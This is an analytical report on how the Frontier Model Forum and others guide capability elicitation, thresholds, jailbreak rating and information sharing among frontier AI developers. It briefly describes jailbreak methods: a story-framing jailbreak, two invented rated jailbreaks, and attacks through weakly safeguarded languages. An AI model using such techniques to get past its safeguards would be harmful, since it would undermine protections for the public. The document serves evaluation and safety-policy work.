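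For software engineering, the effect of a larger token budget depends on the starting budget. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25 per cent. McFadyen and colleagues found that going beyond the largest budgets in common use added only 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. Published evaluations of SWE-Bench Pro have used from about 470,000 to 16 million tokens per attempt, so some stopped when more tokens would still have helped.

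McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit up to 999 answers within one attempt and counted a task as solved if any answer was correct. This raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the gain was 25 points when the model learned after each submission whether it was right, and 9 points when it didn't. An evaluator therefore can't adjust another team's score by a standard amount, and needs to know the set-up that produced it.

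### What the Forum says about elicitation

Most of the Forum's advice on elicitation takes up about 600 words in the part of the April 2025 report about bottleneck assessments.

The Frontier Model Forum's main principle is that evaluators should match their elicitation effort to a realistic adversary, considering how much that adversary would invest and which techniques they could use. A sophisticated group may have the resources to remove a model's safety restrictions, while a less capable one would rely on easily available tools. If the new model is only a small improvement on an earlier one, testers may be able to use past assessments to estimate the gain from elicitation. For a larger improvement, they may need more experiments.

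AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones do, so estimating a new model's gain from an older model's results would tend to give too low a figure. The Forum restricts this shortcut to incremental improvements, which limits the error, but developers may not know that an improvement is incremental until they have tested the model properly.

The Forum recommends working closely with post-training teams, the staff who train a model further after its initial training. They know which techniques work on the model and can help judge which ones an adversary could realistically use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when its harness retained reasoning and used compaction. With OpenAI's harness, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on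 the public leaderboard had got past the first. These results support the Forum's advice, because a developer's own staff are more likely than an outside tester to notice that such a setting is missing.

Developers should also test the model they will release, or one very similar to it. Some are exploring ways to test an earlier snapshot and then use automatic measurements to check that later training hasn't changed the model much. The Forum says these methods are not yet reliable, and that developers therefore estimate conservatively how capabilities might change after the snapshot.

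For dangerous subjects, the Forum describes keeping versions of the model for assessment only. These have reduced safety restrictions, and possibly further training on the capability of concern, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The Forum justifies this by arguing that motivated outsiders could plausibly reach similar capabilities, at least until safeguards become much harder to get around.

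When a model fails a task, the Frontier Model Forum wants testers to work out why. The cause may be easy to fix, such as a poor prompt or a basic tool problem, or it may be a limit that some adversaries could overcome in particular situations but not consistently. It may also be a real limit on what the model can do. Testers would underestimate the model if they treated every failure as a real limit, and overestimate it if they assumed they could fix them all.

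Testers should also compare results with known reference points and treat odd patterns, such as very different scores on similar tasks, as a possible fault in the test. Because later tools can make a negative result out of date, they should allow for future improvements in elicitation techniques or treat the result as valid only for a limited time.

These principles are sensible, and the experiments on computing budgets give more reason to follow them than the Forum had in April 2025. But that doesn't mean they are enough to run a test from.

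### Ten choices in a harmless test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model is nearing a threshold for automating AI research, so it builds a suite of 20 research-engineering tasks. In each task, the model must speed up a working but slow program, such as a script that trains a small image classifier, without losing accuracy. The Forum gives tests of this type as examples, such as implementing efficient algorithms with defined measures of success. Such a suite would not help an attacker, and a model would have no reason to refuse the work, so the guidance could be detailed here, if anywhere.

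The table lists ten choices an evaluator must make and what the April 2025 report says about each. "Answers" means an evaluator could act on the text without making another important decision. "Names" means the report mentions the choice but leaves it open.

| Choice | What the report offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Test the model that will be released, or a very similar one, with its key fine-tuning | Answers |
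| Extra training | Possibly more fine-tuning for the capability of concern, with no amount or stopping point | Names |
| Prompts | Systematic prompting and varied wording, with no method for choosing the best prompt | Names |
| Tools | Scaffolding, and a warning that internet access changes results, with no minimum set | Names |
| Attempts | Several runs, with no number and no rule for combining them | Names |
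| Computing budget | More computing as an elicitation technique, with no limit or way of setting one | Names |
| Human baseline | Four matters to consider: outside resources, time, incentives and expertise | Names |
| Pass mark | A method for biological and similar weapons, and none for research engineering | Omits |
| Margin | Room for better techniques or an expiry date, with no size for either | Names |
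| Reporting | Reports may explain the thresholds and the reasoning, with no settings that they must record | Names |

The Forum presents its expert-level pass mark as an example for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the worry is a novice using a model. In the research-engineering suite, the model works alone. A developer could run hundreds of copies at once, so performance well below an expert's might already speed up research. The argument for the expert threshold needs more support before it can apply to this suite, and the report doesn't provide it.

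Two of the choices that the report only names are enough to change the outcome. Suppose that in one task the model makes five attempts, and its programs run 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.5 times as fast as the original. The average is 1.7. A human expert who had eight hours made the program 3 times as fast, and another who had two hours made it 2 times as fast. A common way to put such results on one scale is

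score = (*m* − *b*) / (*e* − *b*),

where *m* is the model's speed, *e* is the expert's and *b* is the original program's, which is 1. A score of 0 means no improvement and a score of 1 means the model matched the expert. The developer has set the pass mark at 0.5. All these figures are invented.

| | Expert had eight hours | Expert had two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five attempts | 0.35 | 0.70 |
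| Best of five attempts | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The model falls below the mark if an evaluator averages the attempts and gives the expert a full day, and above it with any of the other three combinations. An evaluator using any of the four combinations would have followed the report, which tells evaluators to run the test several times and to consider how much time to give the human participants.

An evaluator can settle one of these choices by working through the Forum's principle of the realistic adversary. Someone who wants a faster program can time all five versions and keep the best, so the best attempt is a fair measure of what the model gives that person. The average would be a better measure on a task where nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. The principle is no help in deciding how long the expert should have, because that depends on what the developer wants to compare the model with.

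The Forum's report could include a rule for combining attempts and a list of settings to report, since both would fit in a paragraph and apply to tests on any subject. A document that covers biology, cyberattacks and autonomous research can't specify every prompt, but an evaluator doesn't need every prompt. The Forum never claimed that its report would work as a test protocol.

### What METR's guidelines add

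The Forum lists METR's guidelines (METR, 2024) among the sources for its report. METR published them in March 2024, and they cover much of the same ground in more detail. They were designed for tests of autonomous abilities, though METR (2024) suggests in its example protocol that they could help with any evaluation that depends on what a model can do.

The Forum's distinction between kinds of failure closely matches METR's. What the Forum calls easily fixable issues are "spurious" failures in METR's guidelines, and its fundamental constraints are "real" failures. METR also has a middle category, "tradeoffs", where a fix for one task may cause problems in another. Its guidelines include instructions and examples. A failure is spurious if a bug cuts off the task description or the model refuses the task, and real if the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. It is a tradeoff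 if the model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

Evaluators then use separate development and test sets, so that they don't tune the model to the tasks that will measure it. On the development set, they look for the most important causes of failure and try to remove them through training or better scaffolding. They can stop once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and every major type of failure, or just the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. They then run the test set, where they may fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, patch the problem and let the model continue, or count the attempt as a success. They must leave real failures as they are.

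The Forum's report doesn't tell developers to keep the tasks they use for adjustments separate from those in the final test, or when to stop adjusting. It does tell them to check that test questions haven't leaked into the training data, which is a related problem, but a team could follow that advice and still spend weeks adjusting its scaffolding to the 20 tasks in the final test. Its score would then be too high, while a team that made no adjustments would get a score that was too low.

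METR is also more specific about tools. It says the model should at least be able to reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and have some way to manage tasks that involve more text than it can take in. If a developer has several versions of the model or the scaffolding, METR wants the developer to use the one that performs best, and to justify the choice if it hasn't tested them all.

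For reporting, METR asks evaluators to read every test run that fell short of the best score and describe why the model failed. A third party can then check the transcripts to see whether the evaluators categorized each failure correctly. The evaluators must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR suggests that another team later try to beat the result, to check whether the declaration was sound.

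As a basis for the margin, METR (2024) ran preliminary experiments with agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate roughly how much a modest further effort at elicitation could improve them. Those models are far behind current ones, so the estimates are out of date. But an evaluator could repeat the experiments with a current model and get a figure, whereas the Forum only advises leaving some margin.

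METR's guidelines also have serious gaps. When METR published them, it hadn't used them to run a full evaluation or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as it expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It tells evaluators to check the whole procedure on a reference model, but it hadn't yet provided the number to compare against. The guidelines don't specify a computing budget or a number of attempts. METR warns that the approach may overestimate a model's capabilities if testers wrongly treat some failures as spurious.

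For the research-engineering suite, METR therefore improves on the Forum's guidance in five of the ten choices: extra training, tools, the handling of prompts, the margin and reporting. An evaluator with both documents could still choose either the best attempt or the average.

### Computing budgets and experimental design

AISI has published the most useful material on computing budgets. Its work with Irregular showed that a 50-million-token attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. This makes the Forum's idea of a realistic adversary somewhat more concrete, because almost anyone who wanted to attack a computer system could afford such an attempt. Those figures make it hard to defend stopping a test at 2 million tokens, at least for cyber tasks.

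Irregular proposes choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI expects this figure to start high, because few attempts succeed on a small budget, then fall, and eventually rise again as attempts that have already gone wrong use up more tokens. The most economical budget is the one where cost per success is lowest.

However, the budget with the lowest cost per success may understate what a model can do. Suppose a model succeeds in 4 of 20 attempts at 2 dollars each, and in 6 of 20 attempts at 10 dollars each. Each success costs 10 dollars on the smaller budget and about 33 on the larger. An evaluator who picked the smaller budget would miss a third of the successes, though a serious attacker could easily afford the larger one.

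McFadyen and colleagues offer a check that suits safety testing better. If *y*(*B*) is the score in percentage points at the largest budget *B*, they calculate

*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

*g* is the rate at which the score is still rising, in points per tenfold increase in tokens. The remaining growth is described as weak if *g* is below 1. In the research-engineering suite, 20 tasks with five attempts each produce 100 results. If each result is either a success or a failure, one extra success in the last doubling of the token budget adds 1 point, and *g* comes to about 3.3. One lucky late success would make the model look as if it were still improving, so the evaluator would need more than five attempts per task to use the check properly.

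When a model's score is still rising at the token limit, an evaluator can at least report that. AISI did so after testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview on simulated attacks against computer networks. It said that it had used a budget of 100 million tokens, that performance was still improving up to that limit, and that it expected more computing to raise performance further. Readers can therefore tell that the result is a lower bound. The Forum says that developers analyse under-elicitation as a possible weakness of their assessments, but it doesn't ask them to state the budget.

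In July 2025, three months after the Forum's report, AISI also published a summary of its own elicitation practices, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. AISI asks its researchers to establish a baseline, decide on the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep training data separate from test data. They report negative results as well as positive ones, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. The summary cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. AISI acknowledges that elicitation is partly a craft and treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms. It lists all the practices in a separate checklist, but says in its general description of its work that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive.

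The Forum's guidance is more helpful on human baselines than AISI's summary because it lists what a developer must decide about the participants. AISI is more specific about how to run the experiment and, in its later work, about how much compute to allow.

### Comparing models while getting the best from each

The Forum tells developers who compare two models to use the same prompting techniques on both. It also tells developers who test for a dangerous capability to get the best performance they can from a model, which may take different prompts for different models. The report gives these two pieces of advice in separate sections and doesn't discuss the conflict between them.

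*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, distinguishes between producing answers and scoring them. It says evaluators should always score with the same criteria and graders. How strictly they should standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test, because a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what that model could do. The paper also says that evaluators who adjust a test repeatedly should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

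In the research-engineering suite, this would mean timing every program on the same hardware with the same accuracy check, while allowing each model its own prompts and scaffolding. It would also produce the record an outsider needs to judge whether the evaluators stopped too early. The document's formal scope excludes tests of agents, which would include this suite, although the Network says many of the practices apply to them. The document is meant for outside evaluators who use existing tests, so it doesn't cover how to build a test.

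### What members report about their own scores

OpenAI has shown that a Forum member can describe elicitation precisely. Its July 2026 article named the two features that raised its ARC-AGI-3 score, so other developers with similar features could try the same experiment. On the launch page for Astra, OpenAI cited the 99.9 per cent result as evidence that the model had reached the top of the benchmark. Both cases concern puzzles, and the more complete set-up made the company's model look better. In an assessment of dangerous capabilities, a higher score can mean more safeguards and a later release, so the company has less to gain from explaining how it got one.

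ARC Prize gave its readers more information than either page did. For each run it published the harness, the reasoning effort, the score and the cost, and anyone can inspect its testing code. It keeps some of the games private so that developers can't train on them, but another evaluator can still rerun the method on the public games and compare the results. The Forum's report doesn't recommend publishing the harness, reasoning effort, score or cost, although a developer could publish all four for the research-engineering suite without revealing any tasks.

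## On which subjects has the Forum published more detail?

The April 2025 report covers every kind of dangerous capability, so some of its vagueness is hard to avoid. The Forum has also published documents on single subjects, some of which are much more specific.

Four questions help to compare the documents. Does the document give a number that an evaluator can apply, such as a pass mark, a sample size or a score? Does it give a scale of ordered levels? Does it name a test that someone else could obtain and run? Does it give a decision rule that tells an evaluator what to conclude or do after a given result? Figures that only describe the state of the field don't count. Details that the Forum copies from its members' own frameworks count in part, because they show what one firm does rather than what the Forum recommends.

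### Biology

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes one core threshold, which the Forum calls an emerging consensus. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with little scientific training get, make or use a biological weapon, compared with other resources available to them. The Forum arrived at this threshold after discussions with members, academics and government officials, and found a version of it in all six members' frameworks.

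Developers could also set thresholds based on the computing power used in training or on the probability or severity of harm. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what a model can do. Harm is closest to what people care about, but nobody can estimate its probability or severity reliably. The Forum explains that capability thresholds have become the most common choice in biology because they reflect what a model can do better than computing power does and can be assessed more reliably than harm. Some developers instead define a harmful scenario and test how far the model helps someone carry it out.

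The threshold depends heavily on the word "significantly", which the Forum doesn't define. Members use "significant", "meaningful" or "material" in their own versions. The Forum accepts that developers must therefore use their judgement and that this makes results harder to compare between firms. It suggests that a shared industry definition might be useful later.

It also leaves open what a model's help should be compared with. In the members' thresholds that the Forum collected in May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI with the tools of 2021. Amazon and Meta used whatever research and tools were publicly available at the time. The choice of baseline can determine the result. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices can complete a harmless laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021, 30 with today's tools, and 40 with a new model. The model adds 30 percentage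 points by OpenAI's baseline and 10 by Amazon's.

The Frontier Model Forum described the drawbacks of both a moving baseline and a fixed one. If the baseline keeps moving, each new model may seem to add little danger, while the danger from all of them together keeps growing. A baseline fixed to a particular year avoids this but may become less useful as the world changes. A month later, the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) still called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that common practices across the industry might help.

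The Forum asks developers to test whether a model does significantly better than other resources at five kinds of task: developing ideas, acquiring materials and equipment, design and troubleshooting, release, and autonomous biological research. It considers benchmarks suitable for testing autonomous research, red teaming by specialists for the development of ideas, and uplift studies for whether a model helps non-experts. But the brief doesn't name a benchmark, set a score or say how many of the five abilities a model must have. The Forum says that no single test is likely to be conclusive and that it remains unclear which combination would be.

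The Forum cautions that crossing the threshold doesn't mean an attack is likely to succeed, since an attacker would still need a laboratory and materials.

The most specific lines in the brief are Anthropic's. Its threshold assumes attackers who have funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise at the start. Someone designing an uplift study could use these assumptions. Google DeepMind's threshold, as the Forum reproduced it, is a substantial increase in a low-resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties, with no time limit or baseline.

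### Cyberattacks

The February 2026 report on cyber risks is more than twice as long as the biology brief, and also covers safeguards and how to test them. The Forum names two core thresholds, which are whether a model can significantly help people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out a complete attack without human help.

The Forum describes agreement on these as an emerging consensus, but the members' own thresholds suggest that it is looser than in biology, where all six describe an attacker with little skill or few resources. In the Forum's table of cyber thresholds, compiled as of January 2026, only Amazon and Microsoft specify how skilled the attacker is. Amazon's attacker is moderately skilled, with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. OpenAI and Meta focus on what a model can do by itself. Google DeepMind's threshold mentions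 uplift in high-impact attacks but doesn't describe who receives it.

The Forum notes that frameworks generally don't set thresholds for what highly skilled groups of attackers could do with a model, although these groups may be the most capable of causing great harm.

The report is much more specific than the biology brief about tests. It describes five methods, including capture-the-flag exercises and cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must work through an attack in several stages. It breaks cyber ability into six areas, among them reconnaissance, social engineering and the use of standard security tools. It also lists nine public benchmarks that members have cited in their own publications:

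| Benchmark | Members that cited it |
|---|---|
| Cybench | Amazon, Anthropic, Meta |
| SWE-bench Verified | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| CTIBench, CyberMetric, SECURE | Amazon |
| CVE-Bench | OpenAI |
| CyberGym | Anthropic |
| CyberSecEval 4 | Meta |
| SecBench | Microsoft |

At most three of the six firms cite the same benchmark, and seven of the nine benchmarks are cited by only one firm. The Forum says the list isn't complete, so some firms may run tests they haven't cited. Still, a reader couldn't use these results to compare all six companies' models on cyber ability. OpenAI has since abandoned SWE-bench Verified, one of the two most widely cited tests.

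The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the weaknesses of the more realistic tests. Capture-the-flag exercises give a model a clear goal, which a real attacker may not have, and the model may have seen published solutions during training. Cyber ranges usually have no defenders. The Forum also says that developers' results are hard to compare because developers elicit performance in different ways, but its cyber report doesn't add to its earlier advice on elicitation.

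The Forum's advice on reaching a decision hardly changed between biology and cyber. The cyber report replaces biology's five tasks with five indicators, such as finding previously unknown software flaws or attacking a well-defended target without help. It repeats, almost word for word, the biology brief's open questions about how much evidence is enough and what "significant" means. An evaluator can therefore choose from nine benchmarks, but the Forum doesn't specify a score on any of them that would be a reason to act.

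### Tests in languages other than English

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) addresses a gap in nearly all of these tests, which are mostly in English. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The Forum says that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. There is emerging evidence that models become less safe outside English, but researchers don't yet know whether the cause is the models, the filters developers put around them, or both. The Forum therefore wants evaluators to test the model and the finished product separately.

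It cites a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest of those tested. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, but in the exercise these automatic grades differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

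The Forum gives unusually firm advice on grading and reporting. It tells evaluators to check an automatic grader separately in each language before relying on it. It also tells them to report how much human graders disagreed and not to combine all results into one score. Results should be reported by language, type of harm and elicitation method, and by dialect or script where relevant.

For example, if a safeguard blocks 98 per cent of harmful requests in nine languages and 60 per cent in a tenth, the average across the ten is 94.2 per cent, but an attacker only needs to use the tenth. The April 2025 report has no comparable list of what to disclose. The advice would also improve tests in English, since evaluators would have to say how they elicited the model.

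The Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers of language coverage: full capability testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum level of safety for languages with little available text. Evaluators would choose the priority languages by number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, and the variety of language families and scripts. The Forum doesn't list any languages or weigh these criteria against each other, so two developers could follow the scheme and still test quite different languages. Jailbreak testing should cover more languages than capability testing, because an attacker can use a language that few customers use.

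The suggested test design could also become large. The Forum recommends testing combinations of at least three factors: language, cultural context, and fluency or expertise. Five languages, three contexts and three levels of fluency would make 45 conditions, each needing enough attempts for a reliable result. The brief doesn't say how many attempts are enough or which conditions to drop if time is short.

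It doesn't provide a test for these subjects either. The only benchmark whose coverage it describes, MLCommons' AILuminate, covers 12 areas of harm in Chinese, English and French. The Forum observes that multilingual benchmarks tend to focus on problems such as hate speech and child safety, and include little on weapons or advanced cyberattacks. It lists common rules for disclosing methods and overall results as future work.

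### Rating jailbreaks

The Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats is the closest the Forum has come to publishing a measurement tool. Version 1.0 was public by 9 November 2026, when Kumari described it in *Explained*, in Business Standard. It rates known jailbreaks rather than model capability, although part of the rating depends on what the model can do once its safeguards fail.

The Frontier Model Forum says that organisations without a common method may rate the same jailbreak differently and spend time on minor problems before serious ones. Its framework combines scores in four categories. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), on the technology site Tom's Hardware, gives the fullest account of the arithmetic. Assessors score each category from 0 to 3. The framework groups the categories into severity and likelihood, and the final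 rating runs from low to critical.

Here are two invented jailbreaks. Jailbreak A gets a chatbot to answer beginners' security questions that its developer wanted it to refuse, but the answers are in any textbook. Anyone can copy the method from a public web page. Jailbreak B gets the chatbot to give expert help with several kinds of serious attack, but a specialist would need a long time to reproduce it, and nobody outside the developer knows of it.

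| Category | What assessors consider | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | What restricted ability the jailbreak unlocks | 1 | 3 |
| Capability scope | How broad or powerful that ability is | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | How easily someone can use the jailbreak | 3 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | How easily others can find and reproduce it | 3 | 0 |
| Simple total | | 8 | 6 |

Simply adding the scores would make A the more serious problem, which is clearly wrong. Ferreira reports that the framework deals with this by using capability gain to set a floor and a ceiling for the final rating. A's low gain score caps its rating, however easily A spreads, while B's high gain score keeps its rating from falling to the bottom just because few people can use B yet.

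Capability gain is therefore the score that assessors most need to agree on, and it may also be the hardest to agree on. A second assessor might decide that a beginner would never have understood the textbook, and give A a 2. That one-point difference could change the limits on the final rating, whereas a one-point difference in ease of discovery would matter less.

The Frontier Model Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. It hasn't announced how it will measure this or how much agreement would be enough. A simple percentage could mislead. If two assessors put 35 of 50 jailbreaks in the same tier, they agree 70 per cent of the time, but if most jailbreaks are minor they might agree on half by chance. A common correction is

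κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Assessors could also agree with each other and still be wrong about the danger. The Forum says it will check whether the ratings reflect meaningful differences in risk, which will be harder because there may be few real attacks to compare them with. It is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026 and will review them with its members before updating the framework. Ferreira cautions against relying on the ratings until the update.

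According to Ferreira, the baseline for capability gain moves as models improve. A jailbreak could get a lower rating next year even if it unlocks the same help, because freely available models may offer that help by then. The Forum warned in its biology brief that a moving baseline can hide a rise in overall danger, but such a baseline makes more sense for rating jailbreaks, since a developer choosing what to fix gains little by blocking help an attacker can get elsewhere. Anyone comparing ratings from different years would need to account for the changing baseline.

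Anthropic, a Forum member, had already released an early draft of a similar framework for rating jailbreak severity in July 2026, developed with outside partners. It also scores four measures, and adds them up to place a jailbreak in one of five bands, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). The resemblance suggests that the Forum built on Anthropic's draft, although Anthropic's head of public affairs credited security experts across the member companies for the Forum's version.

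A public scale also partly answers a complaint from outside the industry. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* objects that developers grade jailbreak reports themselves, using opaque rubrics, and calls on them to publish the rubrics. Outsiders can now rate a jailbreak and challenge a developer's own assessment. But the Forum's announcement doesn't commit any member to using the framework or publishing its ratings, and it doesn't set a deadline or required response for any tier.

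### Ranking the documents

The table scores these documents and the April 2025 report on the four questions, with two points for "yes" and one for "in part".

| Document | Number | Scale | Named test | Decision rule | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Rating Framework (autumn 2026) | Yes | Yes | No | In part: how to rate, not how to respond | 5 |
| Cyber report (February 2026) | No | In part: members' own tiers | Yes | No | 3 |
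| *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) | No | No | Yes | In part: what a negative result supports | 3 |
| Biosafety brief (May 2025) | In part: Anthropic's one-year limit | In part: members' own tiers | No | No | 2 |
| Multilingual brief (July 2026) | No | In part: tiers without languages | No | In part: when to trust an automatic grader | 2 |

The Jailbreak Rating Framework would still rank first after any reasonable change in the scoring, but the order of the other documents could change. The scoring gives a document credit for naming a test even if the test has since become useless, as SWE-bench Verified largely has. It also gives little credit to the multilingual brief for its advice on reporting, which would probably help an outsider interpret a result more than another list of benchmarks would.

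### What has changed since 2024

The Frontier Model Forum has published more detail since 2024, but mostly on cybersecurity. In its December 2024 brief on biological tests, it was still trying to establish a shared understanding of what the tests were and what they were for. Five months later it published a threshold and a list of evidence. On cybersecurity, it published a brief on AI for defence in November 2024, two thresholds and nine benchmarks in February 2026, and numerical scores the following autumn.

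The Frontier Model Forum has published more documents on biology than on cyber risks, but the biology documents are less precise. By the end of July 2026, its publications list included five briefs specifically on biology, one of them about tiers for reporting test results, and one brief and one technical report specifically on cyber risks. The list has no update to the biosafety thresholds of May 2025. The two later biology briefs cover safeguards against misuse and the use of biological tools by AI agents.

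The Forum has published less detail on other subjects. It has a short research update on nuclear security from January 2026, but no separate document on chemical weapons. It also has none on autonomous AI research and development, although tests like the suite of research-engineering tasks would be safe to describe in full.

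## What do the member companies share privately, and under what rules?

The members could be telling each other much of what the public guidance leaves out. A March 2025 agreement lets them share safety information privately, but its text isn't public, so outsiders know its terms only from the Forum's descriptions.

### The March 2025 agreement

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with the firms' lawyers and technical experts to determine what the companies could exchange and which legal protections they would need, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (28 March 2025). It limited the scope to serious risks to national security and public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks and CBRN weapons.

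Only members could take part at first, although the Forum's founding mandate also covers sharing with governments and other interested parties.

The agreement sorts information into three categories:

| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could make a model unsafe, insecure or unreliable | Data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), jailbreaks, and inputs designed to mislead a model |
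| Threats | Attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it | Suspected attackers, their methods, and technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with CBRN weapons, offensive cyber abilities, and models acting autonomously |

As defined, the threats category covers only attacks on the models themselves, which would exclude a criminal using a chatbot to write ransomware. The members probably don't apply the definition that strictly, since the Forum had already arranged briefings on OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, which deal largely with people misusing its models.

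The third category covers only abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, so a large improvement in a model's ability to write advertisements would fall outside it. The first sentence of the Forum's 2025 announcement uses the broader phrase "capability advances", which could mean any large improvement.

The Forum describes the sharing itself as voluntary, so a member that discovers a serious flaw apparently has no duty to tell the others. In his written testimony to the House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Meserole called the arrangement a "side agreement", which suggests that it is separate from the terms of membership.

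Under voluntary sharing, a firm can do better by receiving information without contributing any. Suppose a firm loses 3 units of value, in staff time and risk, when it shares a jailbreak, and each of the other five members gains 1. If all six firms share one jailbreak each, every firm gains 5 and loses 3. If one firm only receives while the other five share, it gains 5 and loses nothing. The Forum hasn't said whether members must contribute in order to receive.

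The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response*, recognises part of this problem. It says that sharing depends on trust, and warns that it soon loses its value if companies fear lawsuits, regulatory penalties or giving their rivals an advantage.

### Nine permitted uses

The May brief also sets out what a company may do with information it receives. A recipient may use it for nine purposes and no others:

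| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its methods for spotting attacks and profiling attackers |
| Safe development of models | Make training safer, for example by fine-tuning on artificial data aimed at a known weakness |
| Incident response | Prepare plans and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Improve its safety and security tests, including benchmarks and red teaming |
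| Safeguards | Strengthen its defences against attacks that are already known |
| Safety research | Study AI safety, and support independent testing of capabilities and safety |
| Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Get better at noticing misuse, intrusions or odd behaviour |
| Vulnerability assessments | Look for weaknesses in its own systems |

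All nine entries serve safety or security, and in six of them the Frontier Model Forum repeats that limit with a word such as "only" or "solely". The other three, on development, research and guidance, have no such word, but each describes safety work.

Suppose one member sends another a jailbreak that hides forbidden requests inside a short story. The recipient could block it, add it to its red-team tests and train its model on invented variations. It couldn't tell customers that its rival's chatbot is vulnerable to the jailbreak, because marketing isn't one of the permitted uses.

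The rule is harder to apply when safety work also improves the product. For example, training a model to recognise the trick might also teach it to refuse fewer requests from ordinary novelists. This probably doesn't break the rule, since the Forum defines the permitted uses by purpose. But employees who move to a product team will still know what they learned, and could use it there.

The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It hasn't publicly described these systems, or said who checks how recipients use the information or what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

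### What the members have exchanged

The first exchanges that the Frontier Model Forum mentioned were briefings on lessons from its members' own publications. They covered several jailbreaks that Anthropic had written about and OpenAI's threat reports. The Forum helped to notify researchers at the other firms. Since those researchers could have read the publications themselves, the briefings would have added most if they came early or included unpublished detail, but the Forum didn't say whether they did either.

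The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 gives the fullest account of sharing under the agreement. It reports that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, and mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a known software flaw works could come from someone repairing a system or attacking it. The resources include documents on emerging practice for what a model should output, and datasets for evaluating those outputs. The Forum hoped to say more about them later in the year, but by September 2026 the publications list on its website had no document on the subject.

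None of the items named in February is clearly a finding about a dangerous capability. The Forum's general statement covers all three categories, so members may well have shared such findings. But its examples are mostly about attacks on models and defences against them, so the evidence is weakest for the category most relevant to capability assessment.

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results "promising" and said the exchange had led to concrete improvements at its member firms. In February it had said only that the information had supported the firms' efforts to improve. It didn't give an example of an improvement either time.

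The Forum also hasn't said how many items the members exchanged, which companies sent or received them, or how quickly recipients acted. The sharing section of its annual report describes only the agreement and its categories. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* cites unnamed sources who say the three companies have been using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a rival's outputs without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google and Anthropic declined to comment.

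The number of items shared wouldn't show much by itself. If a member receives 200 jailbreaks, already knows 150 of them, and finds that 40 of the rest don't work on its model, it has gained 10 useful warnings. Meserole similarly advised policymakers in his testimony to value useful information over volume. Better measures would be how many shared flaws the recipients found in their own models and how many they fixed. The Forum could publish those totals without naming a company or describing an attack.

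### Could an elicitation method pass through the channel?

Suppose a member's model breaks into two of ten practice networks with ordinary tools, and into six of ten with scaffolding that the member has developed. The member could presumably tell the other members that its model can break into six of the networks. It is less clear whether it could also send them the scaffolding, which they would need to run the same test on their own models.

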